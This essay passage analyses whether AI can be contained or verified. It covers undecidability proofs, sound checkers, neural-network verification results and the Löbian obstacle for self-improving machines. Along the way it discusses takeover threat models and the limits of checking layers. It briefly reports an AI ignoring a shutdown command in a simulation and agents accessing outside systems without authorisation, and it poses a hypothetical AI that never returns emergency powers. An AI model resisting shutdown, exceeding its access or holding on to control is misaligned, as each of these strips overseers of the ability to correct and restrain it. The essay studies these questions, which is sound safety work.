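Barwise worried that a model might not fit the world. Proof also has a limit within mathematics itself, which would remain even if every model fitted perfectly. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will harm people. They conclude that nobody can totally contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the brightest humans. The theorem is sound, but the conclusion needs further assumptions.

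### The halting problem

The proof builds on a result that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church reached independently in the 1930s. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 finishes, but one that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no instruction to stop, runs forever.

Other cases are harder, such as a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have suspected since 1742 that no such number exists. If they are right, the program never stops, but nobody could learn this by running it, because after a year of searching it might still stop the next day.

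The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly, in finite time, whether the program will stop. Turing showed that there is no such procedure. His argument uses the fact that a program is text, so it can serve as input to another program or to itself.

1. Suppose a program called Halt gives the correct answer for every program and input.
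2. Use Halt to write another program, Contrary. It takes the text of a program and runs Halt to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Halt's answer is that Contrary stops, Contrary runs forever. If Halt's answer is that Contrary runs forever, it stops.
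5. Either way, Halt is wrong about Contrary. This contradicts line 1, so Halt cannot exist.

Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that anyone with a perfect judge of harm could use it to solve the halting problem.

1. Suppose a program called Harm takes any program and input and always answers correctly whether running them will harm people.
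2. Choose any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation from the outside world, so it cannot hurt anyone itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people.
4. If T stops, HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches it.
5. So Harm's answer about HaltHarm is also the answer to whether T stops.
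6. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

If T searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, Harm would have to settle a question in number theory to determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous.

Nothing in the proof depends on intelligence, and HaltHarm could be a dozen lines long. The theorem applies equally to the programs on an ordinary laptop, although Alfonseca told a reporter that it will be "just a theoretical exercise" if human-level AI never arrives (Yuan 2021).

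Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the general form. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem covers whether a program accepts exactly one password, but not how long the program is, because length concerns only the text and anyone can measure it.

Alfonseca and colleagues infer from Rice's theorem that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. But the theorem only rules out a procedure that can tell, for every possible program, whether it is superintelligent, so people might still recognise superintelligence in a particular machine by watching what it does.

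### A checker that may refuse

Alfonseca and colleagues require a containment strategy to stop a machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act when there is not. Without the second requirement, containment is easy, because a checker that blocks every program will never let a harmful one through.

A useful checker falls between a perfect one and one that blocks every program. A checker is sound if it never approves a harmful program, and incomplete if it rejects some harmless ones.

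Suppose a hospital wants to check programs that each control a drug pump for one day, and up to 10 milligrams a day is safe. A checker reads each program's text without running it. It approves a program only if none of the instructions to give the drug are inside a loop and the amounts they give add up to no more than 10 milligrams.

| Program | Drug the patient would get | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|
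| Give 2 mg, wait four hours, give 2 mg | 4 mg | Approve |
| Repeat three times: give 2 mg | 6 mg | Refuse, because the instruction is in a loop |
| If it is before noon, give 6 mg; otherwise, give 6 mg | 6 mg | Refuse, because 6 + 6 is more than 10 |
| Search for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, then give 50 mg | 50 mg if the search ends, otherwise none | Refuse, because 50 is more than 10 |

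The checker is sound because, without loops, each instruction runs at most once, so the pump can't give more than the total written in the program. The last program is a version of HaltHarm, and the checker rejects it without determining whether the search ends. If the search never ends, the hospital has lost a program that was harmless but of little use.

A better checker could count the repetitions in the second program and approve it. But no improvement will produce a checker that always answers, approves every harmless program and never approves a harmful one, because that checker would be Harm, which the theorem rules out.

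The hospital could also ask programmers to attach a proof that their program is safe, and several current proposals for advanced AI include a similar requirement. Checking a finite proof always finishes. But Pérez-Acle's result about rulebooks implies that, whatever axioms the hospital accepts, some harmless programs can't be proved safe from them.

The hospital robots of 2006 work in a similar way. They act only when there is a proof that the action is permitted, and otherwise call a human. The theorem therefore doesn't refute their design, but it does mean that under a rich enough code they will sometimes call a human about a harmless act.

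Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions are possible, but say that even the best would have an arbitrarily small, positive error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful. (Their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, lacks this concession.) The pump checker also makes errors, but only by refusing harmless programs, which an optimist can accept.

The theorem does not establish how many useful programs a sound checker would refuse, or how many refusals an optimist can accept. If the checker had to refuse every advanced AI system, people would either go without those systems or run them unchecked.

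### From every program to one machine

Alfonseca and colleagues expect that a sound checker would have to refuse to approve a superintelligence. They argue that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence that helps with epidemics or poverty would need powerful sensors and would take the state of the world as input. They assume it must be able to simulate any program, and that its programming language includes at least one harmful instruction.

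These assumptions don't quite lead to their conclusion. A machine could run any program in isolation and then display only the first ten characters of the result on a screen. Engineers could still prove that this machine never starts a motor, even though it can simulate every computation. The theorem's proof relies on this kind of isolation when it assumes that T can't hurt anyone. HaltHarm is hard to judge because a harmful act depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation, and designers can restrict that link. The seL4 kernel does so by denying a program access to the motors. The kernel can't restrict what a person does after reading the screen, so even ten characters could lead to harm if they were a door code.

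CSER suggests designing an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. It notes that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for what they choose to compute. This is a good answer to the theorem, but people want AI systems that can write and run programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue from very small programs to very large ones. A "busy beaver" is a simple machine that starts with a blank tape and, before stopping, leaves the most marks possible for its number of internal states. The best five-state machine leaves 4,098 marks and takes 47,176,870 steps. A six-state machine found in 2010 takes more than 10^36,534 steps, far too many to run one by one. No procedure can identify busy beavers in general, and the researchers think it reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligence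 is even harder.

But a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. People can solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, even though no method solves them all. seL4 is vastly larger than any six-state machine, but its developers were able to prove what it does because they had designed it for proof. When the 2021 paper appeared, there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody had been able to prove run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

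Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applies Rice's theorem to agents. He represents an agent's life as a sequence of inputs and outputs, and an ethical code as the set of sequences that count as good. No automatic procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it will always act well. Jilk points out that people can prove by hand that some agents will, such as one that never does anything. But for an agent that learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might learn.

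He describes a checking layer as the easier alternative because it doesn't have to predict what an agent will do. Engineers could verify it once and leave it unchanged while the agent learns, which supports the 2006 design.

However, an agent may propose to start another program. To assess that act correctly in every case, the checking layer would have to assess every program the agent might start, which brings back the halting problem. It could reject any program that comes without a proof, but this rule would make a coding assistant much less useful. Jilk considers allowing only successors that have the same checking layer, but this limits what the agent can build, and he doubts that anyone can always tell whether a series of acts amounts to installing the layer.

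Jilk concludes that people should stop using the language of certainty about general AI. This conclusion goes beyond Rice's theorem and rests largely on the difficulty of predicting physical and social consequences, and on the gap between symbols and what they stand for. A rule such as "never kill a human" needs a model of the ways to kill someone, and he doubts that any list of them could be complete. He counts the 2006 paper among the attempts to formalise approaches that verify a machine's intentions but not the results. He still thinks these methods may be useful in narrow domains.

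### Machines designed to stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but draw a more hopeful lesson. They explain that if a perfect verifier existed, an adversary could put a copy of it inside an AI model, run it on the model's own code, and make the model do the opposite of what the verifier predicted. They conclude that developers should build models only from parts that provably have the desired property, combined in ways that provably preserve it, rather than build an arbitrary model and then try to verify it.

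The researchers start with neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, because it does a fixed amount of work on each input. They also assume that developers have a "judge", a program that always correctly determines whether a given output is acceptable for a given input.

Developers could then, in principle, check the network on every possible input, but in practice there are far too many. A black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels contains 400 bits, so there are about 10^120 such pictures.

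Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a checking layer that runs the judge on each output as the network produces it. If the judge rejects the output, the system replaces it with a default output that the judge accepts. The argument that this works is short and convincing, since the system never releases an output that the judge rejects, whatever the network computes.

But somebody has to write the judge, which the researchers call the main difficulty. To rule out a takeover, the judge would have to recognise every output that contributes to one, so it would need most of what the optimist's first and third assumptions require. The design also needs an acceptable default for every situation, and an aircraft short of fuel may not have one.

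Loops create another problem. A language model that always finishes its answer becomes an agent when another program keeps feeding its answers back to it, and this process might never end. A judge of the final result would then have nothing to judge. The researchers propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest making the agent's utility fall over time:

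U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems more reliable than the penalty, because the penalty stops only a machine that pursues this utility.

Melo and colleagues illustrate the danger with the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. A time limit would have saved him from a slow flood, but not from a broom that flooded the house in five minutes or enchanted a second broom before its time ran out. The researchers acknowledge that a machine that always halts may still be misaligned, and that the same techniques can produce a provably misaligned machine. They claim that whether a machine is aligned becomes decidable once it must halt.

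A proof also does not require the program to halt. The model lift runs indefinitely, and a few lines of reasoning show that it never moves with its doors open. More generally, designers should choose machines they can analyse, and a guaranteed stop is one way to make analysis easier.

### Computers with finite memory

Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it receives no new input and is still running after 2^M steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same steps forever. Running its program for 2^M steps is therefore enough to determine whether the program ever stops.

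This reply is correct, but it helps the optimist very little. One megabit of memory, tiny by present standards, allows 2^1,000,000 states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Melo and colleagues would prefer limits of around 2^80 states, but a million processors each performing a billion steps a second would still need about 38 years to go through them all. They add that the analysis requires a larger computer than the one under examination, and that verifying that computer would require a larger one still. A machine with internet access might also rent more memory, and then the limit on its own memory would no longer apply.

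The people who verified seL4 used arguments that cover many states at once instead of checking each state separately. A single argument can cover every state in which a program lacks permission to write to memory, however many there are. Finite memory makes verification possible in principle, but in practice verification depends on a design that allows such arguments.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

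Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further than the theorem about harm. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he gathers arguments from several fields that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* draws on Yampolskiy's work and defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI system does and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario.

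One of Yampolskiy's arguments concerns the order "Disobey this order". If a machine obeys the order, it disobeys it, and if it disobeys, it obeys. So no machine can follow every order that people can put into words. But no person can either, and preventing a takeover does not require obedience to contradictory orders. A machine given such an order could report the contradiction.

Yampolskiy also argues that verification leads to a regress. Trusting a program requires a verifier, which may be another program or a person, and since that verifier can make mistakes, it needs a verifier too, and so on. He is right that this chain never ends in certainty, but each verifier can be easier to trust than the thing it verifies. The seL4 proof is very long, while the core of a proof checker can be short enough for several experts to read, and other people will have tested it on unrelated proofs. The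 regress shows, as Fetzer's objection already did, that the trusted base is never empty, but it doesn't show that the remaining doubt is large.

The theorems of Turing and Rice are beyond dispute, and so is Löb's theorem, which Haider cites on machines that design their successors. But the wider case also depends on two inferences that these theorems do not support. The first is that because no procedure works for every program, nobody can prove a particular program safe. The pump checker is a counterexample. The second is that because nobody has complete control, nobody has enough control. Even Haider, who says her five constraints together prove containment impossible, recommends monitoring and human oversight to reduce the risk.

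Some of the constraints do not rest on theorems. Haider argues on philosophical grounds that no code can contain an AI system, because people disagree about ethics. She also cites a simulation in which an AI system ignored a shutdown command because its reward function gave it too little incentive to comply. That is evidence against one design, but an impossibility proof has to cover every design.

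Others have reported even the original theorem as a claim about control. IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from the institute of one of the paper's authors, says the researchers showed that controlling such a machine would not be possible. But people can keep something in check without being able to predict what it will do, as a bank does with its cashiers. Yuan reports that Alfonseca asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but societies have often stopped individuals from seizing power. The theorem does not establish whether they could also stop a machine far more capable than any individual, which is an empirical question.

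Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, likewise argue from undecidability that full control of AI agents is impossible. They propose a mixture of agents with different aims, so that no single agent can dominate. To test this, they had language models debate ten ethical topics while contrarian participants tried to change the models' opinions. Openly available models changed their positions more often than commercial ones. The researchers see this diversity as a source of resilience, but their experiment measured opinions across 1,029 comments and doesn't show that rival agents would restrain one that was trying to take over.

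### Why Bringsjord rejects a utilitarian car

Bringsjord has proposed a limit of his own, though he remains an optimist. In 2016 he and Atriya Sen urged carmakers to hire logicians to build ethical control into the operating systems of self-driving cars. But they also claimed that nobody can engineer an ethically correct self-driving car if the ethical code is utilitarian.

The code in question is act utilitarianism, under which an act is obligatory if and only if, of everything the agent could do at that moment, it produces the greatest utility for the greatest number. Philosophers have long objected that this is too demanding. Suppose a magazine advertisement says that a small donation will feed a starving child for a year, so you donate, as the code requires. On your way to buy dinner you meet a beggar who needs your money more than you need groceries, and then you remember that a nearby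 shelter is short of volunteers. If you always do what the code requires, obligations like these will keep you from buying dinner.

A car would have the same difficulty. While driving a passenger to the airport, it could almost always do more good by doing something else, such as taking a stranger to hospital. Bringsjord and Sen expect the problem to become much worse when cars share information, because millions of connected cars would find far more opportunities to do good than any person could. The cars would have a duty to set aside people's plans in favour of plans that people could not understand.

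Unlike Turing's theorem, this argument is informal and depends on what counts towards utility. A utilitarian could reply that people would stop using cars that abandoned them, and that this loss belongs in the calculation. Including it would probably stop the car from abandoning its passenger on many ordinary journeys. But act utilitarianism judges each act separately, so the car would still have to abandon its passenger whenever doing so produced more good overall, even after counting that loss.

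Bringsjord's remedy is a different ethical code, based on the ideas of the philosopher Leibniz, which he wants logicians to work out. He sees the problem as a reason to choose the code more carefully, not to give up on proof. But his 2006 safeguard would not catch a bad choice. As with the hospital's code J, it would allow whatever the installed code permits, even if that meant overriding everyone's plans.

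## Trained neural networks: what has been proved about them

The hospital robots had an ethical code that overseers could read, and a theorem prover used its sentences as premises. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which contain no such sentences. Their behaviour comes from training, in which a program shows the network examples or gives it rewards, and adjusts its internal numbers (called weights or parameters) until its outputs improve. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) consider it impossible to reason about a large network by hand.

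An overseer who dislikes what code J makes R1 do can find the rule responsible and delete it. In a network, the same tendency may depend on millions of weights that also contribute to good behaviour. Developers can include O* in plain English in a language model's instructions, but these are just another input to the model. Nothing in its design ensures that its answers follow logically from O*.

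So the 2006 argument does not directly apply to these machines, although engineers can still put a verified checking layer around a network. To prove something about the network itself, they have to treat it as a large formula and show that every input in a certain range gives an output in a certain range.

### Collision warnings for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues did this for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

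Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network's inputs vary continuously, so there are always untested encounters between the tested ones.

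A network consists of units in layers. Each of the 300 hidden units here multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results with a constant, and applies a function called ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If the sum z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. If z is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are active, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether it violates a linear property. The difficulty is that most units can be in either state, depending on the input.

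Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that takes one input, x, and outputs the sum of two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. There are four cases.

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | What this implies about x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x = 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | x is between 0 and 1 | x, so at most 1 |
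| Inactive | Active | x is between −1 and 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = 0 | 0 |

The property holds in every case, which completes the proof. Katz and colleagues write that this network's output always equals its input, but with the weights in their own equations an input of −1 gives an output of 1. (The slip does no harm, because their example uses only inputs from 0 to 1.)

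A third unit could be active or inactive in each of the four cases, which makes eight. With n units there can be 2^n cases, so 300 units allow about 2 × 10^90. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a follow-up by the same group, cites this growth as a limit on what such methods can handle.

The program Reluplex avoids splitting most units into their two cases, active and inactive. It searches for an input that breaks the property, temporarily allowing a unit's output to disagree with the ReLU formula. It repairs these disagreements one by one, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also calculates limits on each unit's sum, which often show that only one case is possible. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, these limits often determined the case for all the others.

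Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This is a milder obstacle than the theorem about harmful programs, because the number of cases to check is finite and a correct method will always reach an answer given enough time.

### What the proofs found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The table lists six of them, with the total running time over the networks for which the check produced an answer.

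| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit. | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score. | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
| In certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict". | 42 | Holds for all | 8 hours |
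| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn. | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn. | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn. | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |

The third row is the kind of result an optimist wants. For those 42 networks, no combination of speeds and angles in the specified range, tested or untested, produces the dangerous advice.

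The failures were useful too. In the last row, the program found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In the second row, 35 networks broke the rule because they tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The developers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification, which people had to discover by thinking about aircraft.

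These proofs cover the advice given to an aircraft, but not whether following it avoids a collision. As with the Bristol robot, the outcome is a separate question, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. They also admit that their program rounds numbers as it calculates, so its answers are not fully guaranteed.

### The state of the field in 2026

Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the tasks, proving the property in 59 per cent and finding a counterexample in 35 per cent.

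The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task, and α,β-CROWN finished many in about two seconds. Faster hardware probably explains some of this, but the methods have also improved.

The best tools first calculate a range for every unit. Suppose a unit computes 3x − y, where x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1. Its sum is between 2 and 6, so the unit is always active and needs no splitting. These ranges are quick to calculate but can be too wide. In the network with two hidden units, each unit's output is between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1, so the ranges show only that the two outputs add up to at most 2. If the tool splits the inputs at x = 0, one unit's output is always 0 in each half, and the limit falls to 1. The tools keep splitting until they have a proof or run out of time.

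The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five groups of tasks.

| What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognises road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies images (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifies images (small vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

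VGGNet-16 is the largest network in the competition, with about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. But the smallest image classifiers in the table were far harder to verify. They are transformers, the type of network that language models are based on, and their units do not simply switch between two linear cases. The task designers had made these networks shallower and narrower than usual, but had also removed the images that a simple method could handle.

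Most of the image tasks concern robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer when each pixel of a particular picture changes by no more than a tiny amount. Proving this guarantees protection against one kind of attack, but only for pictures very close to ones that people have already labelled. One network, trained to withstand fairly large changes, classified 57 per cent of test photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was both correct and robust for only 35 per cent. The verifier ran out of time on just over one per cent, so for most of the other correctly classified photographs there is a small change that fools the network.

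The 94 per cent share also needs some caution because the main track contains tasks that at least half of the entrants voted to include, not a random sample of what engineers might want to prove.

The tools are part of the trusted base, and they can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. This may be a breakthrough, but the organisers would have had little chance of catching a false claim, because the task setters had removed most images with known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would reduce the need to trust the tools.

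The second-place tool, Vibecheck, offers the optimist some encouragement. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 tasks, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. AI systems may therefore reduce the work needed for verification, as some researchers expect them to do for ordinary software.

### Proofs about language

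The sentence classifier is the example closest to how a chatbot behaves. One version is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and another handles medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which is treated as a point in space. To set the task, researchers took a sentence, produced variations with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

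Verification failed in 662 of 1,080 boxes. Some of these failures may not matter, because a point in a box need not correspond to any actual sentence. But even a successful proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. If a user phrases the question in a way the researchers did not think of, the sentence could fall outside the box, and the proof wouldn't apply.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) proves lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. One way to prove such a limit is to test the network on every possible list. A computer can test all of the about 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but there are about 280 trillion lists of eight.

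A shorter proof has to cover many lists at once, and it is easier to write if you know how the network works. Someone might discover, for example, that the network gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it. A verifier program takes this explanation and the network's weights, and calculates how often the network must be right in the worst case consistent with both. Gross and colleagues found that better understanding led to shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to grade explanations of networks, since a faithful explanation gives a tighter limit.

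The networks had one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. Small errors that no explanation covered also added up and weakened the proofs, a problem that Gross and colleagues call a key obstacle. They suggest that later work might settle for guarantees about typical cases. Neither such a guarantee nor a limit on average accuracy would rule out a takeover, for the same reason that a high average was not enough for the hospital robots.

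Work from 2026 covers larger models, but with less certainty. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checks on BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million. The method checks whether a model's output stays the same when the numbers that represent a text change slightly. For GPT-2, this output is the next word or word fragment, chosen from 50,257 possibilities.

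The method relies on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, the researchers found no wrong certificates in 450 checks. But for one size of change, raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 reduced the share of cases they could certify from 54 to 40 per cent. Their confidence in the multiplier comes from random trials and deliberate attacks, so these results are closer to thorough testing than to proof.

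Even these models are small. Hatfield-Dodds calls a model with a few billion parameters small, and three billion is more than 20 times as many as VGGNet-16 has. VGGNet-16 also does not produce text, remember a conversation or use tools.

### Specifying "does not seek control"

Even if a future tool could handle a network of any size, an optimist would still have to specify the property to prove. The tools need a property stated in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, such as "if the intruder is directly ahead, the score for 'clear of conflict' is not the lowest". None of the properties that Ladner and colleagues describe is about seeking control, and it is hard to see how to write one that is.

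An AI agent built on a language model produces text, some of which operates other software. It might, for example, write a request for access to a second server. The request could read the same whether the agent needed the server for its work or was taking one of a hundred steps towards control of the company's network. A ban on all such requests would be easy to specify but would make the agent much less useful, while a ban on only the unnecessary ones would need a definition of what every task requires.

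Robustness does not solve this problem. Developers might prove that a model refuses a particular request to help with a coup, and all requests very close to it, but that would prove nothing about a request that nobody recognises as part of a coup. The developers of ACAS Xu could compare its networks with a table of good advice, but no such table exists for the use of power.

OpenAI reported that AI agents it was testing reached outside systems without authorisation in July 2026. A rule against that is much easier to state than a rule against seeking control, because engineers can list the systems an agent may contact. But the rule concerns connections between the model and other computers, so a robustness proof about the model's answers would not have shown that the rule held.

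Some researchers include the surroundings in what they verify. One group of tasks in the competition joins a controller for a small drone to a second network that models how the drone moves. α,β-CROWN proved that the controller keeps the drone stable in 68 of 80 tasks and found counterexamples in the other 12. Those proofs hold for the real drone only as far as the model is accurate. A similar proof of "does not seek control" would need a definition of control and a second network that models people and institutions, so it would depend on both the optimist's first and third assumptions.

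Retraining a network raises the same difficulty as changing seL4's code. When the ACAS Xu developers retrain a network to correct its advice after a weak left turn, its advice in every other situation may change too, so they would have to check every proved property again. That is easy with tools that need a few seconds, but it would be much harder for a large AI model that its developers update every few months.

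## Machines that must prove their successors safe

When the ACAS Xu developers retrain a network, people can check the new version before anyone uses it. A self-improving machine would have to check each new version itself, perhaps many times a day. The optimist's fourth assumption, that the guarantee survives changes to the machine, would then depend on what the machine can prove about its successor.

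Suppose a program, Grid 1, runs an electricity network and acts only when it has a proof that the act is safe. It has designed Grid 2, which plans better and follows the same rule. Switching Grid 2 on is itself an act, so Grid 1 needs a proof that it is safe. Grid 1 can't check Grid 2's future acts one by one, because it would have to work out in advance what a better planner will do. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) studies how a machine can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

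Grid 2 acts only on proofs that its actions are safe, so if whatever has a proof is true, everything Grid 2 does is safe. This general argument would be enough for the guarantee without predicting what Grid 2 will do, but the problem is its assumption that whatever has a proof is true.

### What a system can prove about itself

Let T be the axioms and rules that Grid 1 reasons with. We assume that T is consistent (it proves no contradiction), that it includes ordinary arithmetic, and that a program can list its axioms. A proof is a string of symbols, and numbers can represent strings, so T can express statements about its own proofs. Prov(P) stands for "P has a proof in T", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. As before, T ⊢ P means that T proves P, and T ⊬ P means that it doesn't.

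Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that no such system can prove its own consistency:

If T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬Prov(⊥).

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

If T ⊢ Prov(P) → P, then T ⊢ P.

So T can prove "if P has a proof in T, then P is true" only when it can prove P anyway. Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

1. Suppose T proves Prov(P) → P but does not prove P.
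2. Add ¬P to T and call the result T*. T* is consistent, because if ¬P led to a contradiction, T would prove P.
3. T* contains ¬P and proves Prov(P) → P, so it proves ¬Prov(P).
4. T* therefore proves that T has no proof of P. By the reasoning in line 2, which T* can carry out, it also proves that T* is consistent.
5. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so T must prove P after all.

### Three generations

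Grid 1's general argument needs Prov(*a* is safe) → *a* is safe, for every act *a*. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every act is safe, including cutting off a hospital. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The obstacle remains even if the successor is no cleverer, so Grid 1 could not use this argument to approve an exact copy of itself.

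A machine could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. For example, T1 could be a system T0 plus the axiom "every act that T0 proves safe is safe", and T2 could be T1 plus the same axiom about T1.

| Machine | Reasons in | Successors it can approve by the general argument |
|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | T2 | Those that reason in T1 or T0 |
| Grid 2 | T1 | Those that reason in T0 |
| Grid 3 | T0 | None, unless they reason in something weaker still |

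Grid 3 may run the network well, but it can't approve a Grid 4 that reasons the same way, even if the only change is a corrected typo.

The owners could start with T1,000,000, which would allow a million generations. They would lose little in everyday work, because the extra axioms are about trusting other systems, and a proof about voltages will seldom need them. But a program that revises itself every second would use up a million generations in under twelve days. The owners would also have to believe all million axioms at the start.

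### Ways round the obstacle

Designers could let the chain run forever, with each version trusting the next. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes what can go wrong in a model based on formal logic. Some simple approaches leave a machine unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites, which is the Löbian obstacle. Others allow it to put off an important task forever, which is the procrastination paradox. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that technical methods can avoid the Löbian obstacle, but they say these methods only partly address the underlying puzzles.

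Suppose Grid 1 takes emergency powers after a storm and must return them to people some day. Each day it can return them or leave this to tomorrow's version. Tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that people get the powers back, so their return seems assured and waiting another day is permissible. If every later version reasons the same way, the powers never return. That would be a takeover, because the machine would have lasting control, even though each version had what looked like a proof that the control was temporary. A deadline prevents this, because if the powers must go back by Friday, Friday's version can't pass the duty on. But somebody has to set a deadline for every such duty.

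In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard proposes avoiding infinite sets. Gödel's theorem needs arithmetic, which involves infinitely many numbers, but current physics limits the universe to at most about 10^120 bits. Hibbard proposes a logical theory for such a universe that is both consistent and complete, so every statement it can express can be proved or disproved. As with the argument from finite memory, there would be far too many cases to check one by one, so in practice a machine would still need general arguments about proofs nobody has written yet.

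### Leaving the trust to people

Optimists have a simpler reply, which is that engineers can vouch for T so the machine doesn't have to. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but engineers can have good reasons outside T to believe that its proofs are sound. The seL4 developers rely on their proof assistant in this way. Grid 1 would then have to prove only that Grid 2 never acts without a proof in T that the action is safe. That is a fact about Grid 2's code, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Grid 1 from proving it. People make the inference from "T proves it safe" to "it is safe", and they can do so once for all later generations.

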